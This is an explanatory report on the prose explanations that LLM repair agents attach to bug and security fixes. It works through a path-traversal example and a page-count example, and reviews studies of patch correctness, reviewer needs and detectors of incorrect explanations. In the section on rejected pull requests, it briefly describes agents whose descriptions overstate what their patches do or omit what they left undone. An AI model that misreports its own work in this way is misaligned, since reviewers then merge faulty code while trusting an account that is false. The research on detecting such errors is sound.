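# Natural-language explanations attached to AI-generated bug and security fixes

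## The text that comes with a machine-made fix

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that builds tools to fix bugs in programs. Given a program with a known bug, such a tool proposes a patch, which is a change to the source code. Programmers usually read a patch as a diff, which lists the lines removed and the lines that replace them. Some bugs are also vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private files or take over a machine. Many current repair tools run on large language models, which can write prose as well as code, so their patches come with text such as an account of what was wrong, a note on the danger, or a title and summary. The person reviewing the patch sees this text while deciding whether the code is good.

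### From bug report to merged code

A repair starts from evidence of a fault, such as a user's bug report or an alert from a scanner, a program that searches source code for dangerous patterns. Engineers find many memory errors by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one crashes it. After such a crash, according to *AgenticRepair* (2026), security engineers usually study the failing run, describe the vulnerability in plain language and attach the output of a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory accesses and prints where they happened.

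A fix can come from an agent, a language model that searches files, edits them and runs commands in a loop. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) lists what an agent typically receives: a description of the bug, the project's code at the faulty version, and sometimes build instructions and a proof-of-concept exploit, which is an input that triggers the vulnerability and so shows that it is real. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) presents a system in which, after each edit, a verifier compiles the project, replays the crashing input and runs the project's existing tests, in that order. If a check fails, its output goes back to the agent, which tries again, for at most 150 turns. The run ends the first time a patch passes all three checks, so the agent never looks for a better one.

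The patch then goes to a person. On GitHub, it arrives as a pull request, which *Explainable Software Bot Contributions* (Monperrus, 2019) divides into the patch, a title and a message. A project maintainer reads it and merges it into the main code, rejects it or asks for changes. In some systems, a machine reviews the patch first. The reviewing agent in *EviRepair* (2026) is prompted to base its verdict on the task, the candidate patch, the test evidence and a model of the vulnerability, a list that does not include the patch writer's argument for the patch.

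Text enters the repair process at several points. The alert or bug report exists before the repair begins. During diagnosis, an agent may write a report on the flaw. Reports from *RAVEN* (2026), a system for memory-corruption bugs, contain a title, a summary of two to four sentences, the root cause, the impact, the likely entry points for an attacker, a proposed fix and an explanation of why it works. The pull request's title and message come last, after the patch is ready.

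### One small fix and its three texts

Take an invented web application that lets people download files from an upload folder.

```python
UPLOADS = "/srv/app/uploads"

def read_upload(name):
    path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The value of `name` comes from the visitor's request. For `report.pdf` the function returns the report. For `../config.ini` it returns the application's configuration file, passwords included, because the two dots mean "one folder up". This is path traversal, number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community list of weaknesses in software and hardware; the entry's full name, in MITRE's *CWE-22*, is "Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory". GitHub's scanner CodeQL has a rule for file paths that depend on user input, with a security severity of 7.5. An agent that starts from such an alert might return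 this patch:

```diff
 def read_upload(name):
-    path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
+    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name))
+    if not path.startswith(UPLOADS + os.sep):
+        raise PermissionError(name)
     return open(path, "rb").read()
```

`realpath` resolves the dots in the path to find where it leads, and `os.sep` is the slash that separates folder names. The function passes the project's two tests, which check that `report.pdf` opens and that `../config.ini` raises an error.

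Three kinds of text can accompany this diff. A rationale gives the reason why the code was wrong and why the patch puts it right:

> `read_upload` joined the requested name to the upload folder without checking where the result pointed, so a name containing `../` could lead out of the folder. The patch resolves the path and requires it to begin with the folder's path followed by a separator, so no request can reach a file outside the folder. Files in subfolders open as before.

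A vulnerability description is about the flaw and would read the same whatever patch followed. It covers the type, location, cause, conditions of attack and impact:

> `read_upload` has a path traversal vulnerability (CWE-22). The function builds a file path from the request parameter `name` and does not confine it to the upload folder, so anyone who can request a download can read every file the server process can read.

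A change description tells the reader what the patch alters. It can be a commit message, which the project's version history stores next to the change, or the title and message of a pull request:

> Confine downloads to the upload folder. Resolve the requested path in `read_upload` and raise `PermissionError` if it lies outside `UPLOADS`.

This report uses "explanation" for any of the three when the kind does not matter. These texts are accurate because every statement in them is true of the code. They would also be faithful if they described what led the model to write this patch, but nobody can tell that by reading them.

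### The same fix without the separator

Suppose the agent had left out `+ os.sep` and written the check like this:

```diff
+    if not path.startswith(UPLOADS):
```

Both tests still pass. But `startswith` compares characters and ignores where a folder name ends. If the server also has a folder `/srv/app/uploads_private`, a request for `../uploads_private/salaries.pdf` resolves to a path that starts with `/srv/app/uploads`, so the function returns the file.

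The text for this prefix patch would read just as well. The vulnerability description would still be true without any changes, since it concerns the old code. The rationale would need only a small change, to say that the patch "requires it to begin with the folder's path, so no request can reach a file outside". A reviewer who compares that sentence with the diff finds that the code does resolve the path and require that beginning. But the conclusion that no request can reach a file outside is false, and to see this the reviewer has to think of a neighbouring folder, which neither the text nor the diff mentions.

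Human programmers have made the same mistake. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in plexus-utils, a library that the Java build tool Maven and its plugins rely on. In 2016 the project fixed a path traversal flaw in its archive extraction with a `startsWith` check that lacked a separator. A second fix added the separator in 2025, more than nine years later. The 2016 programmers had correctly identified the weakness and its location in the code, but they drew the boundary in the wrong place. Agents can also diagnose a flaw correctly and then repair it badly. In one case in *Security in a Workflow* (2026), a team of agents correctly identified the weakness type, location, root cause and impact of CVE-2026-3547, but the patch that followed kept the original flaw in its loop condition. An accurate vulnerability description is therefore weak evidence that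 the accompanying patch is correct.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it removes the bug and keeps the intended behaviour. Both versions of the download fix are plausible, but only the one with the separator is correct. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines a correct patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". *ComPass* (2026) ties correctness to equivalence with the developer's intended fix, and uses "overfitting" for plausible but incorrect patches. Usage varies. In *ExploreRepair* (2026), a patch on the main benchmark counts as plausible once it blocks the exploit, and as "successful" if it also passes the project's unit tests.

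In practice, plausible patches are often incorrect. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one agent patch 101 known vulnerabilities and another attack the result. In 41 runs, the attacker found a new working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. That figure is an upper limit on truly different attacks, because the system ran each exploit to confirm that it worked but did not automatically check that it was more than a variation on an earlier one. The main runs used Claude Haiku 4.5. With three other models, the share of such runs ranged from 31% to 47%.

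Ordinary bug fixes can also pass tests without being good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of open-source projects judge 296 pull requests from AI agents. The maintainers did not know who or what had written them, and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure is adjusted because they accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had actually merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were badly written, so the share that was incorrect is smaller than the share rejected.

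### Closing the hole and keeping the function

A fix for a vulnerability must block the attack and its close variants, and it must keep the program working. The prefix patch fails the first condition. A patch that rejected every `name` containing a slash would meet that condition on a Linux server but fail the second, because people could no longer download `2026/report.pdf` from a subfolder. That patch would still pass both of the project's tests.

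*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes an extreme case from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The vulnerable function converted a name to a number and used it as an array index without checking that the array was long enough. The developers added the missing check. An incorrect candidate patch also reversed the test for a successful conversion, so the function rejected every name it could convert, including valid ones. The patch still removed the crash, and the project compiled and passed its tests.

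The loss can be much subtler. Le and colleagues discuss a bug in `range()`, a function in the PHP language that produces a series of values. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the interpreter. One possible patch adds a check where the old code went wrong and raises an error unless both arguments are strings. It stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP accepts on purpose. The patch fails only the test that the developers wrote alongside their own fix.

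*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The top three blocked the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks, but only 75% to 82% when further crashing inputs were added. When the patched program also had to behave properly on harmless inputs, about half of the patches passed. These tasks are harder than a random sample would be, because Shen and colleagues picked vulnerabilities whose real cause lies away from the point of the crash.

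Sarker and Lahiri's remedy is to run the old and the patched program on harmless inputs and report any difference. Their method also flags some of the developers' official patches. In another OpenSC fix, the developers removed a memory error and, in the same edit, made the function return an error on a failure that the old code had ignored. The comparison detects the change in behaviour, but neither it nor the diff shows whether the change was intended. The patch's author can explain that in one sentence, which is a good reason to want text with a patch.

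### Explanations at almost no cost

For a long time repair tools offered hardly any text. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how GenProg, one of the early systems, searched through variants of a program, guided by tests. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* that a search that tries one change after another never works out a root cause, so a record of it explains little to a human reader. Urli and Seinturier (2018) report in *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* that Repairnator, a bot that began watching open-source projects for failing tests in February 2017, had studied 11,523 failures and produced patches for 15 bugs. Its pull requests carried a generic title such as "Fix failing build" and a short message that a person had written. Monperrus, who worked on the bot,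 called the results "dry patches" and warned that developers often ignore or reject contributions without an explanation. Scanners relied on templates, and some still do. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, the help page for CodeQL's path rule, gives every project the same warning and advice. Kang and colleagues then had a language model form hypotheses about a bug, test them in a debugger and pass the log to the developer along with the patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues paid 45 cents on average for a single attempt to repair a vulnerability, and a few paragraphs of explanation add almost nothing to that cost.

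This makes a clear explanation weaker evidence that a patch is good. When a human contributor had to write it, explaining a fix clearly took effort and some understanding of the code, so a reviewer could reasonably count the explanation in the patch's favour. A language model can write an equally clear account of the prefix patch.

Text can still direct attention to what matters. A rationale for the download fix might add that the separator is there because a neighbouring folder's name can begin with the same letters. A reviewer who read this would know which characters the security of the fix depends on, and would know to look for them in a patch that lacked them. But text can also replace inspection. The reviewer reads a fluent paragraph, feels that the matter is clear and approves a diff that nobody has examined. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives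 reasons to expect this. Programmers have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it by hand, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it and never find out. People also overrate how well they grasp explanations in particular, and they tend to trust automated systems more than they should, which is known as automation bias. Spinellis is writing about the code itself, but the argument applies at least as strongly to prose, which is easier to read than code and easier to accept without checking.

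It is unclear whether explanations mainly help reviewers tell correct fixes from wrong ones or mainly make them more willing to accept fixes. A higher approval rate is not enough to tell, because the rate would also rise if reviewers merged both the separator patch and the prefix patch.

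## What reviewers say they need to know

Programmers say they want explanations, whatever effect these have on reviewers' judgment. *ExplainBench* (2026), a benchmark for the explanations that coding agents write, refers to "a consistent demand for explanations" and ranks them second, after the patch itself, among the things developers want from a repair tool. The two surveys behind that claim support a weaker one.

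### Two surveys of programmers

In June 2021, Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues asked people who build software 35 questions about program repair tools (*Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, 2021). They recruited through company contacts and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where only 34 of 134 responses were usable. After they removed managers, researchers and data scientists, 103 respondents remained, most of them developers. Of these, 72% were willing to review machine-made patches. The same share would look at no more than five before losing interest, and 63% would not wait more than an hour for a patch.

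Explanations rank second, after the patch itself, among the outputs respondents wanted, but this ranking rests on one free-text question about how they would like to work with a repair tool. Nine of 103 people wanted an explanation of the problem and its root cause, eight wanted a list of alternative patches, and six wanted a test report. When asked in another free-text question what further evidence or explanation should accompany a patch, ten people wanted a summary of what had been wrong and how the patch fixed it, and 78 named nothing.

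Agreement was much higher when Noller and colleagues supplied the answers. Of their respondents, 93% said extra test cases would raise their trust in a patch, and 85% said it would help to know which lines the tool had identified as faulty and where it had placed the fix. For 76%, trust would increase if the tool showed its code coverage, meaning how much of the program the tests had run. These percentages are not comparable with the nine, because people tick a box more readily than they type a sentence, and anyone who wanted a written explanation had to think of it unprompted. We don't know how many would have ticked "explanation" if it had been an option.

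Later accounts omit the numbers. *Program Repair* (2022), an overview of the field, calls it "essential" for developers to see evidence and explanations. Noller and colleagues conclude more cautiously that full trust requires a person to review the patch, and that explanations, like test reports, can make that review easier.

The other survey is larger but covers fault localization, in which a tool points to the code most likely to contain a bug and leaves the repair to the programmer. For *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016) questioned 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries. According to ExplainBench, respondents said they would use such a tool's explanation to judge its result. But pointing to the wrong code mostly wastes time, whereas a wrong patch that passes its tests can go into the product unnoticed.

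Both surveys also predate the tools that now write these explanations. Respondents in 2016 and 2021 had to imagine an explanation from a debugging or repair tool, and they presumably assumed it would be true.

### What a patch explanation contains

For a more detailed idea of what reviewers might need, one can look at what human contributors tell them. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *How to Explain a Patch*, read the titles, descriptions and discussions of 300 bug-fixing pull requests that six Java projects had merged. They sorted the contents into five elements. Applied to the download fix with the separator, the scheme looks like this:

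| Element | What it tells the reader | In the download fix |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | When the bug occurs | A visitor requests a name that contains `../` |
| Consequence | What goes wrong, or what should happen instead | The server returns a file from outside the upload folder |
| Position | Where the bug is | `read_upload` |
| Cause | Why it occurs there | The function never checks where the joined path leads |
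| Change | How the patch repairs it | It resolves the path and requires it to begin with the folder's path and a separator |

Contributors rarely gave all five. A typical explanation had two or three and left out what the reader could work out. When contributors mentioned a consequence, 87% of the time they gave only one of the expected and actual behaviour, since one usually implies the other. They left out line numbers, which the diff shows, and assumed the reviewer knew the project.

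The scheme describes what people usually write when they explain a pull request. Liang and colleagues studied only merged pull requests, assuming that their explanations had been more or less adequate. They left out rejected ones because a well-explained request can fail for other reasons, such as incorrect code. This exclusion is sensible, but it means the study cannot show which elements helped reviewers decide.

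A reviewer could receive all five elements for the prefix patch, check each one against the code and still approve it. The patch's table would differ only in the last row, which would omit the words "and a separator" and still be true. The missing information is which requests the new check must refuse and which it must still serve. It must refuse a file in any neighbouring folder, whatever the folder's name, and serve files in subfolders. None of the five elements covers the requests it must still serve. A reviewer could test a statement of both requirements by trying a few requests.

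Researchers have since used part of the scheme to grade machine-written explanations. In *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs*, Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 repair 18 faulty programs for quantum computers and explain each repair, using four prompts that gave the model different amounts of information about the bug. Two graders then judged whether each explanation was correct, complete and free of needless complexity on the position, the cause and the change separately. Depending on the prompt, the explanations were correct about the position in 12 to 14 of the 18 programs, about the cause in 12 to 14, and about the change in only 5 to 9.

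GPT-5's low score for describing the change is surprising because it had just written the change, but the grading may partly explain the score. Yoshida and colleagues measured correctness against the developers' own fix, so a true description of a different fix could count as incorrect. The graders also disagreed on about a fifth of their judgments. The low score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 misdescribes its patches, although it may do so in some cases.

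Readers often want to know what a patch is for, which is hard to learn from the code. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) studied an early GitHub feature that used GPT-4 to write summaries of pull requests. The study collected 18,256 pull requests from 2023 that contained such text and examined the 311 whose descriptions people had edited further. The additions included template text (137 times), links to related issues or documents (136), the intent of the pull request (77) and information about testing (55). Some of the links probably also conveyed intent, because a reader who follows one to the bug report learns why the change exists.

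People also deleted text. One generated summary of a change that lowered the log level of some messages also included claims of better readability and performance, which the developer removed.

ExplainBench cites Xiao and colleagues as saying that intent is "often missing yet desired" in generated text. This applies to the descriptions people edited, but most authors left theirs unchanged after the summary appeared, either because it was good enough or because they did not care. The summary feature also dates from 2023. A current repair agent usually starts from a bug description, so it has at least some account of the intent.

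### What developers look at

What people do with a patch can differ from what they say they want. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues recorded the screens of 12 MIT computer science doctoral students as they tried to fix two bugs in unfamiliar C code, one in an image library and the other in PHP. All 12 received background on each bug and the exact line at fault. Six also received five patches per bug, without explanations. For each bug, all five patches passed the tests, but only one was correct. The instructions warned that a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong.

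The patches did not help. Both groups submitted roughly the same number of correct fixes, and neither was noticeably faster. The six people with patches submitted 12 fixes, seven of which were supplied patches they had not altered. Few of those seven were the correct patch. Five patches is also the most that a majority of respondents to Noller and colleagues' survey would have been willing to review.

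On average, the six participants spent 21% of their time on the five patches, or about eight minutes of a 40-minute session. They spent another 7.5% searching the code for variables that the patches used. One participant looked through a whole PHP source file for `ht` because an incorrect patch contained the condition `ht == 4`. The participants spent the rest of their time on the faulty code, the tests and the background material.

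The participants already had what Liang and colleagues call the position, the condition and the consequence. They were looking for the cause, and for how the proposed change connected to the rest of the program. In the survey, 85% had considered the location helpful for checking a patch, but most choices in the experiment were wrong even though everyone had the exact line.

The participants also spent little time on patches that made a drastic change. Two of the ten patches disabled an entire branch of the code, and participants spent only about 3% of their time on them, though one was the correct fix for the PHP bug. A sentence explaining why the branch had to be disabled might have made people look again. But an equally fluent sentence beside the `ht` patch might have led the participant to skip the search that gave them a chance to notice the patch was wrong. The study is too small to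 show which effect would be larger. Its participants also didn't know the code and had no debugger, unlike most maintainers.

Practitioners can also ask for more accuracy than they need. In a questionnaire by Xia, Bao and colleagues, about 74% of practitioners said they would call a fault localization tool successful if the faulty code was among its first five suggestions. The same team later gave 36 professionals real bugs from four Java projects, in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*. Some worked with a list of suspicious lines from a simulated tool. The professionals took 11 minutes on average to find and fix a bug with a list that met the top-five standard, compared with 26 minutes without a tool. A list that always put the faulty line between sixth and tenth place still cut the average to 16 minutes.

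### Why maintainers reject agents' fixes

More recent evidence comes from rejected pull requests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) draws on a public collection of pull requests by coding agents, including 3,225 bug fixes that Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude had written or helped write for GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Of these, 1,497 (46%) were closed without being merged. Two of the researchers read the discussions for a random sample of 306 of the rejected fixes to identify why each was rejected, and the third settled disagreements. They found no clear reason for 151, about half.

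The remaining 155 fall under 14 reasons, none of which is a missing or unclear explanation. The table groups them by what a good explanation could have done. The grouping is a matter of judgment, and the counts come from Abujadallah and colleagues.

| What a good explanation could have done | Reasons for closing the pull request | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent failed or reached a usage limit (26); builds or tests failed (21); another pull request replaced it (18); wrong repository (2); the project's architecture had changed (1); it was only a trial (1) | 69 |
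| Perhaps attracted a reviewer | Automatic closure after a period without activity | 53 |
| Exposed the problem sooner | Incorrect fix (17); incomplete fix (2); misunderstood requirement (2); damage to existing behaviour (1) | 22 |
| Argued for the fix | The project preferred another approach (8); low priority (3) | 11 |

So a better argument could have rescued at most 11 fixes that someone had considered and turned down, which is 7% of the cases with a known reason. Even that estimate is generous, since a maintainer who has already solved the problem another way has little reason to reconsider. The 53 inactive pull requests are harder to interpret. A clearer description might have persuaded somebody to look at them, but it's also possible that nobody read the descriptions they had.

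In the 22 cases with a faulty patch, an accurate explanation would have led to the same rejection with less work. In some of them, the explanation may have made matters worse. One maintainer complained that "this PR is not doing what it says". A description of what the patch left undone would have helped there, but an agent is unlikely to write one if it treats the task as finished.

The sample includes only fixes that people rejected, so it leaves out any incorrect patch that was merged with the help of a convincing description.

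### Wanting explanations and judging better

Noller and colleagues asked several questions about whether some item would increase the respondent's trust in machine-made patches. Like a higher approval rate, a rise in trust is useful only if it is larger for correct patches than for wrong ones. A question about trust cannot separate acceptance bias, a general readiness to accept patches, from discrimination, the ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones.

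Respondents could not easily have judged whether explanations improved their decisions. They would have to know which of their past approvals were mistakes, and reviewers often learn that late or never. The faulty check in plexus-utils lasted more than nine years before the second fix, and its reviewers would have had no reason to doubt their judgment if someone had surveyed them during that time. Satisfaction ratings, such as those Kang and colleagues collected for their debugging tool, have the same weakness.

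Merge data don't show what reviewers need to know. Xiao and colleagues compared pull requests that had generated text with about 50,000 from the same projects that had none, weighting the two groups to match on 17 measures such as change size and author experience. Review took 19.3 hours less with generated text, and the odds of a merge were 1.57 times as high. In a project that merges 76% of the pull requests it closes, this would mean about 83%.

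Xiao and colleagues treat this as an effect of the tool. But more organised contributors may also have been quicker to adopt it, which the weighting would only partly correct. Even if the text did cause the extra merges, the data do not include whether the merged code was correct. There is also little evidence of what anyone checked, because the median pull request in both groups received no reviewer comments.

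## Right and wrong reasons for a fix

A rationale can help a reviewer judge a patch only if its truth is related to the correctness of the code. This relationship is weaker than it looks, because a patch can be wrong even when its rationale is true, or correct even when its rationale is false. In either case, the rationale may have played no part in producing the code.

### True reasons and actual reasons

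An explanation can be accurate, meaning true of the code, without being faithful to what led the model to write the patch. A function that works out how many pages a list of `n` items fills shows the difference:

```python
def page_count(n, size):
    return n // size
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, so `n // size` gives two pages for 25 items at ten per page, and nobody can reach the last five. A model might change the line to `(n + size - 1) // size` and explain that rounding down loses a partly filled last page. That explanation is accurate, but it is faithful only if the lost page influenced the model's choice. The new expression is a common idiom, and a model could reproduce it because similar code usually contains it, then supply the reason afterwards.

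Accuracy is enough for a reviewer who can check everything. They can run the function on a few numbers, and the results won't depend on how the model arrived at the code. Faithfulness matters when the reviewer draws conclusions about parts they haven't checked. A false statement about the bug makes the whole patch suspect if it shaped the patch, but it is much weaker evidence about the code if the model made it up after writing the patch.

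### Four combinations of patch and rationale

Suppose the project's only test for this bug checks that 25 items at ten per page fill three pages. Two patches pass it. Adding `size - 1` before the division rounds up and is correct. Adding 1 after the division is wrong, because 20 items then fill three pages. Each patch could come with an accurate or an inaccurate rationale:

| | Accurate rationale | Inaccurate rationale |
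|---|---|---|
| **Correct patch:** `return (n + size - 1) // size` | "`//` rounds down and loses a partly filled last page. Adding `size - 1` first makes it round up." | "`//` counts pages from zero, so every total was one too low. Adding `size - 1` restores the missing page." |
| **Wrong patch:** `return n // size + 1` | "`//` rounds down and loses a partly filled last page. The patch adds one page to every result." | "`//` rounds down and loses a partly filled last page. The patch adds one page when the last page is partly filled." |

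A reviewer sees one patch and one explanation, and has to work out which cell they are in. The top left is the easy case, because both are correct and the reviewer can merge the patch. In the bottom right, the explanation describes what the code should do, so comparing it with the diff shows that the `+ 1` is missing its condition. The reviewer should reject this patch rather than only ask for better wording.

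Suppose a patch is correct but its explanation gives the false reason that every total was one too low. A reviewer can find the error by running the old code on 20 items, which correctly gives two pages. The error is a reason to distrust the explanation and test the code more thoroughly, but not to reject the patch if it proves correct. The reviewer should still have the explanation corrected before merging, because a maintainer who later trusts the commit message and wants a simpler formula could switch to `n // size + 1`, which would be right only if every total had been one too low. The download fix carries a similar risk. If its commit message gave Windows support as the reason for `os.sep`, a maintainer whose servers all run Linux might delete it and reopen the vulnerability.

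An accurate explanation of a wrong patch is harder to handle because it matches the diff, as the five elements did for the prefix patch. The explanation contains enough information to reject the patch, since "every result" includes the result for 20 items, but the reviewer has to ask whether every result should change. The reviewer can rely on the explanation as a description of the patch, but must then compare the described behaviour with what the program is meant to do.

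### How often models misread the bugs they repair

It is hard to say how often real repairs fall into the mixed cells, because few researchers have graded both the patch and the model's account of the bug. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a total of 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. Besides writing patches, each model did three tasks meant to show whether it understood the bug. It picked out the tests that the bug causes to fail, predicted which lines of the function run during those tests, and wrote new tests that expose the bug.

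Cai and colleagues study "hallucination", which they define as output that looks plausible but has no proper basis in the evidence about the bug. For patches, this covers almost any failed repair, including code that does not compile. They examined 812 repairs by hand and found 590 (73%) to be hallucinated in this sense. The table shows their counts added up across models and tasks.

| What was wrong with the patch | Repairs |
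|---|---|
| It changed code that did not cause the bug | 271 |
| It changed the right code but followed the wrong approach | 109 |
| It used a name that does not exist in the project | 65 |
| It made only part of the necessary change | 52 |
| It set a condition too broadly or too narrowly | 20 |
| It called a function incorrectly | 15 |
| It broke the syntax or structure of the program | 14 |
| It added conditions that the fix did not need | 14 |
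| It handled only the case in the tests | 12 |
| It lacked an import or dependency | 11 |
| Other | 7 |

The prefix patch for the download function would count as setting a condition too broadly, a fairly rare mistake here. Nearly half of the faulty repairs changed something other than the cause. In those cases, an explanation that named the changed code as the cause would be false, and a reviewer who knew the program might notice. About 16% of the hallucinated patches passed every test the developers had written.

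These rates are probably worse than a current repair agent would achieve. Cai and colleagues began the experiments in November 2025 and collected one response per task, with no second attempt after a failure. The models saw only the faulty functions and some tests, and could not search the project. Missing context probably explains many of the invented names, since some of the developers' fixes relied on helper code outside the functions shown.

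Better understanding was associated with better fixes. Cai and colleagues scored the models' choice of failing tests from 0 to 1 with the F1 measure, which penalises both missed tests and wrongly included ones. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 on bugs where its patch passed the developers' tests and 0.21 where it did not. The other two models showed similar gaps. The gap was much smaller for predicting which lines run. Claude scored 0.75 with passing patches and 0.71 with patches that compiled but failed.

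The mixed cases were common, however. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the new tests that accompanied passing patches were invalid because they failed to expose the bug, contradicted the developers' fix or did not run. Of the new tests that accompanied failing patches, 26% to 43% were valid. In nine cases, a model wrote a test that its own patch passed and the developers' fix failed, so an incorrect test appeared to confirm an incorrect patch.

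Easy bugs may account for much of the link between understanding and repair, since a model is more likely to both understand and fix them. The study also cannot fill in the four-cell table directly, because it measured understanding through tests and line numbers instead of prose, and most of its comparisons rely on whether a patch passed the tests, which doesn't guarantee that the patch is correct.

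### Searching an explanation for contradictions

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assessed the correctness of 1,756 explanations from three repair systems. Two annotators compared each explanation with the buggy program, the developers' fix, the model's own patch and the failing tests, and a third joined when the two disagreed or were unsure. They judged 1,217 explanations (69%) incorrect. The systems ran on GPT-4o and on CodeLlama 13B, a small open model from 2023, so this rate is a poor guide to current tools.

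MetaReJ aims to detect such explanations automatically, without a correct one to compare them with. It works like an oral examiner who asks related questions and listens for contradictions.

1. **Transform the buggy program.** MetaReJ draws on 40 rewrites that preserve a program's behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and 20 that alter it, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. It runs the tests on each variant. An equivalent variant must fail the same tests as the original, and a non-equivalent one must fail different tests. MetaReJ discards the rest and keeps five of each kind, chosen for variety.
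2. **Ask for new explanations.** The model receives its original patch and one variant, and explains how to fix the variant. This gives ten new explanations.
3. **Ask whether they apply.** The same model then answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether each new explanation applies to the original program.
4. **Count the contradictions.** The answer should be "yes" for equivalent variants, which contain the same bug, and "no" for the others. Each contradiction counts as 1 and each "not sure" as 0.5. MetaReJ divides the sum by ten and flags the original explanation as incorrect if the result exceeds 0.5.

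Nguyen Tung and colleagues illustrate this with JacksonCore-8, a Defects4J bug in a Java library that reads and writes the JSON data format. One function returns a piece of stored text:

```java
if (!_hasSegments) return _currentSegment;
```

The function is missing a check for whether `_currentSegment` is null, Java's marker for a missing value. ReInFix, running on GPT-4o, explained this correctly and added the check. ThinkRepair, running on CodeLlama, attributed the bug to returning the segment, although that is correct whenever the segment exists. Its patch passed the tests but was incorrect.

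MetaReJ made an equivalent variant by rewriting the function as nested `if` and `else` blocks, and a non-equivalent one by changing `_inputStart >= 0` to `_inputStart > 0` elsewhere in the function. ThinkRepair answered that its explanation for the equivalent variant did not apply to the original, but that its explanation for the non-equivalent variant did. Both answers were contradictions, so it scored 1. ReInFix gave the expected answers and scored 0.

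Across the three systems, MetaReJ had an average precision of 0.92 and an average recall of 0.64. Precision is the share of flagged explanations that really were incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect explanations that it flagged. The third measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), combines all four possible outcomes. Here TP stands for incorrect explanations that the detector flagged and FN for those it missed, while FP stands for correct explanations that it flagged and TN for those it left alone:

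```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP+FP) × (TP+FN) × (TN+FP) × (TN+FN))
```

An MCC of 1 means perfect detection, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means wrong every time. MetaReJ's average was 0.39.

The precision looks much better than the MCC because most of the explanations were incorrect. A detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.69 on this dataset. DrHall, an earlier method that asks the model whether its own answer is untrue, flagged nearly all of ThinkRepair's explanations. Its precision was 0.87 and its recall 0.98, but it recognised none of the 54 correct explanations, and its MCC was −0.06.

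The last column of the next table gives the share of incorrect explanations among those that MetaReJ accepted, calculated from the labelled counts and MetaReJ's reported rates.

| System | Incorrect among all explanations | Precision | Recall | MCC | Incorrect among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 88% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 72% |
| ReInFix | 57% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 42% |
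| MORepair | 71% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 50% |

The other rates reported for MORepair, which also ran on CodeLlama, imply a precision nearer 0.86. A flag from MetaReJ is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the explanation is right, since about half of the explanations MetaReJ did not flag were incorrect.

MetaReJ misses errors that a model makes consistently. In another Defects4J bug, Lang-12, a function that generates random strings doesn't check whether its list of characters is empty. ThinkRepair attributed the bug to an unrelated condition and changed its `&&` ("and") to `||` ("or"). It gave the same wrong diagnosis for an equivalent variant and confirmed that it applied to the original. It also rejected the explanation it had written for a non-equivalent variant. Both answers were as expected, so MetaReJ found no contradiction.

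Another limit is that MetaReJ's prompts contain the buggy program, the patch, a variant and the new explanations, but not the explanation being judged. MetaReJ therefore measures how consistently a model handles a bug and a given patch, and uses the result to predict whether the original explanation is right. If the same model had written both rationales in the top row of the page-count table, MetaReJ could not tell them apart.

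### Whether a false reason means a bad patch

Nguyen Tung and colleagues justify their detector with the claim that "incorrect explanations indicate unreliable repairs that fail to fix bugs". JacksonCore-8 and Lang-12 both fit this claim, because in each case the patch and the explanation were both wrong. But the annotators graded only the explanations. Testing the claim would require knowing how many of the 1,217 incorrect explanations came with a correct patch, and the published results do not show this.

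The claim also depends on faithfulness, since a false diagnosis counts heavily against the patch only if it guided the patch.

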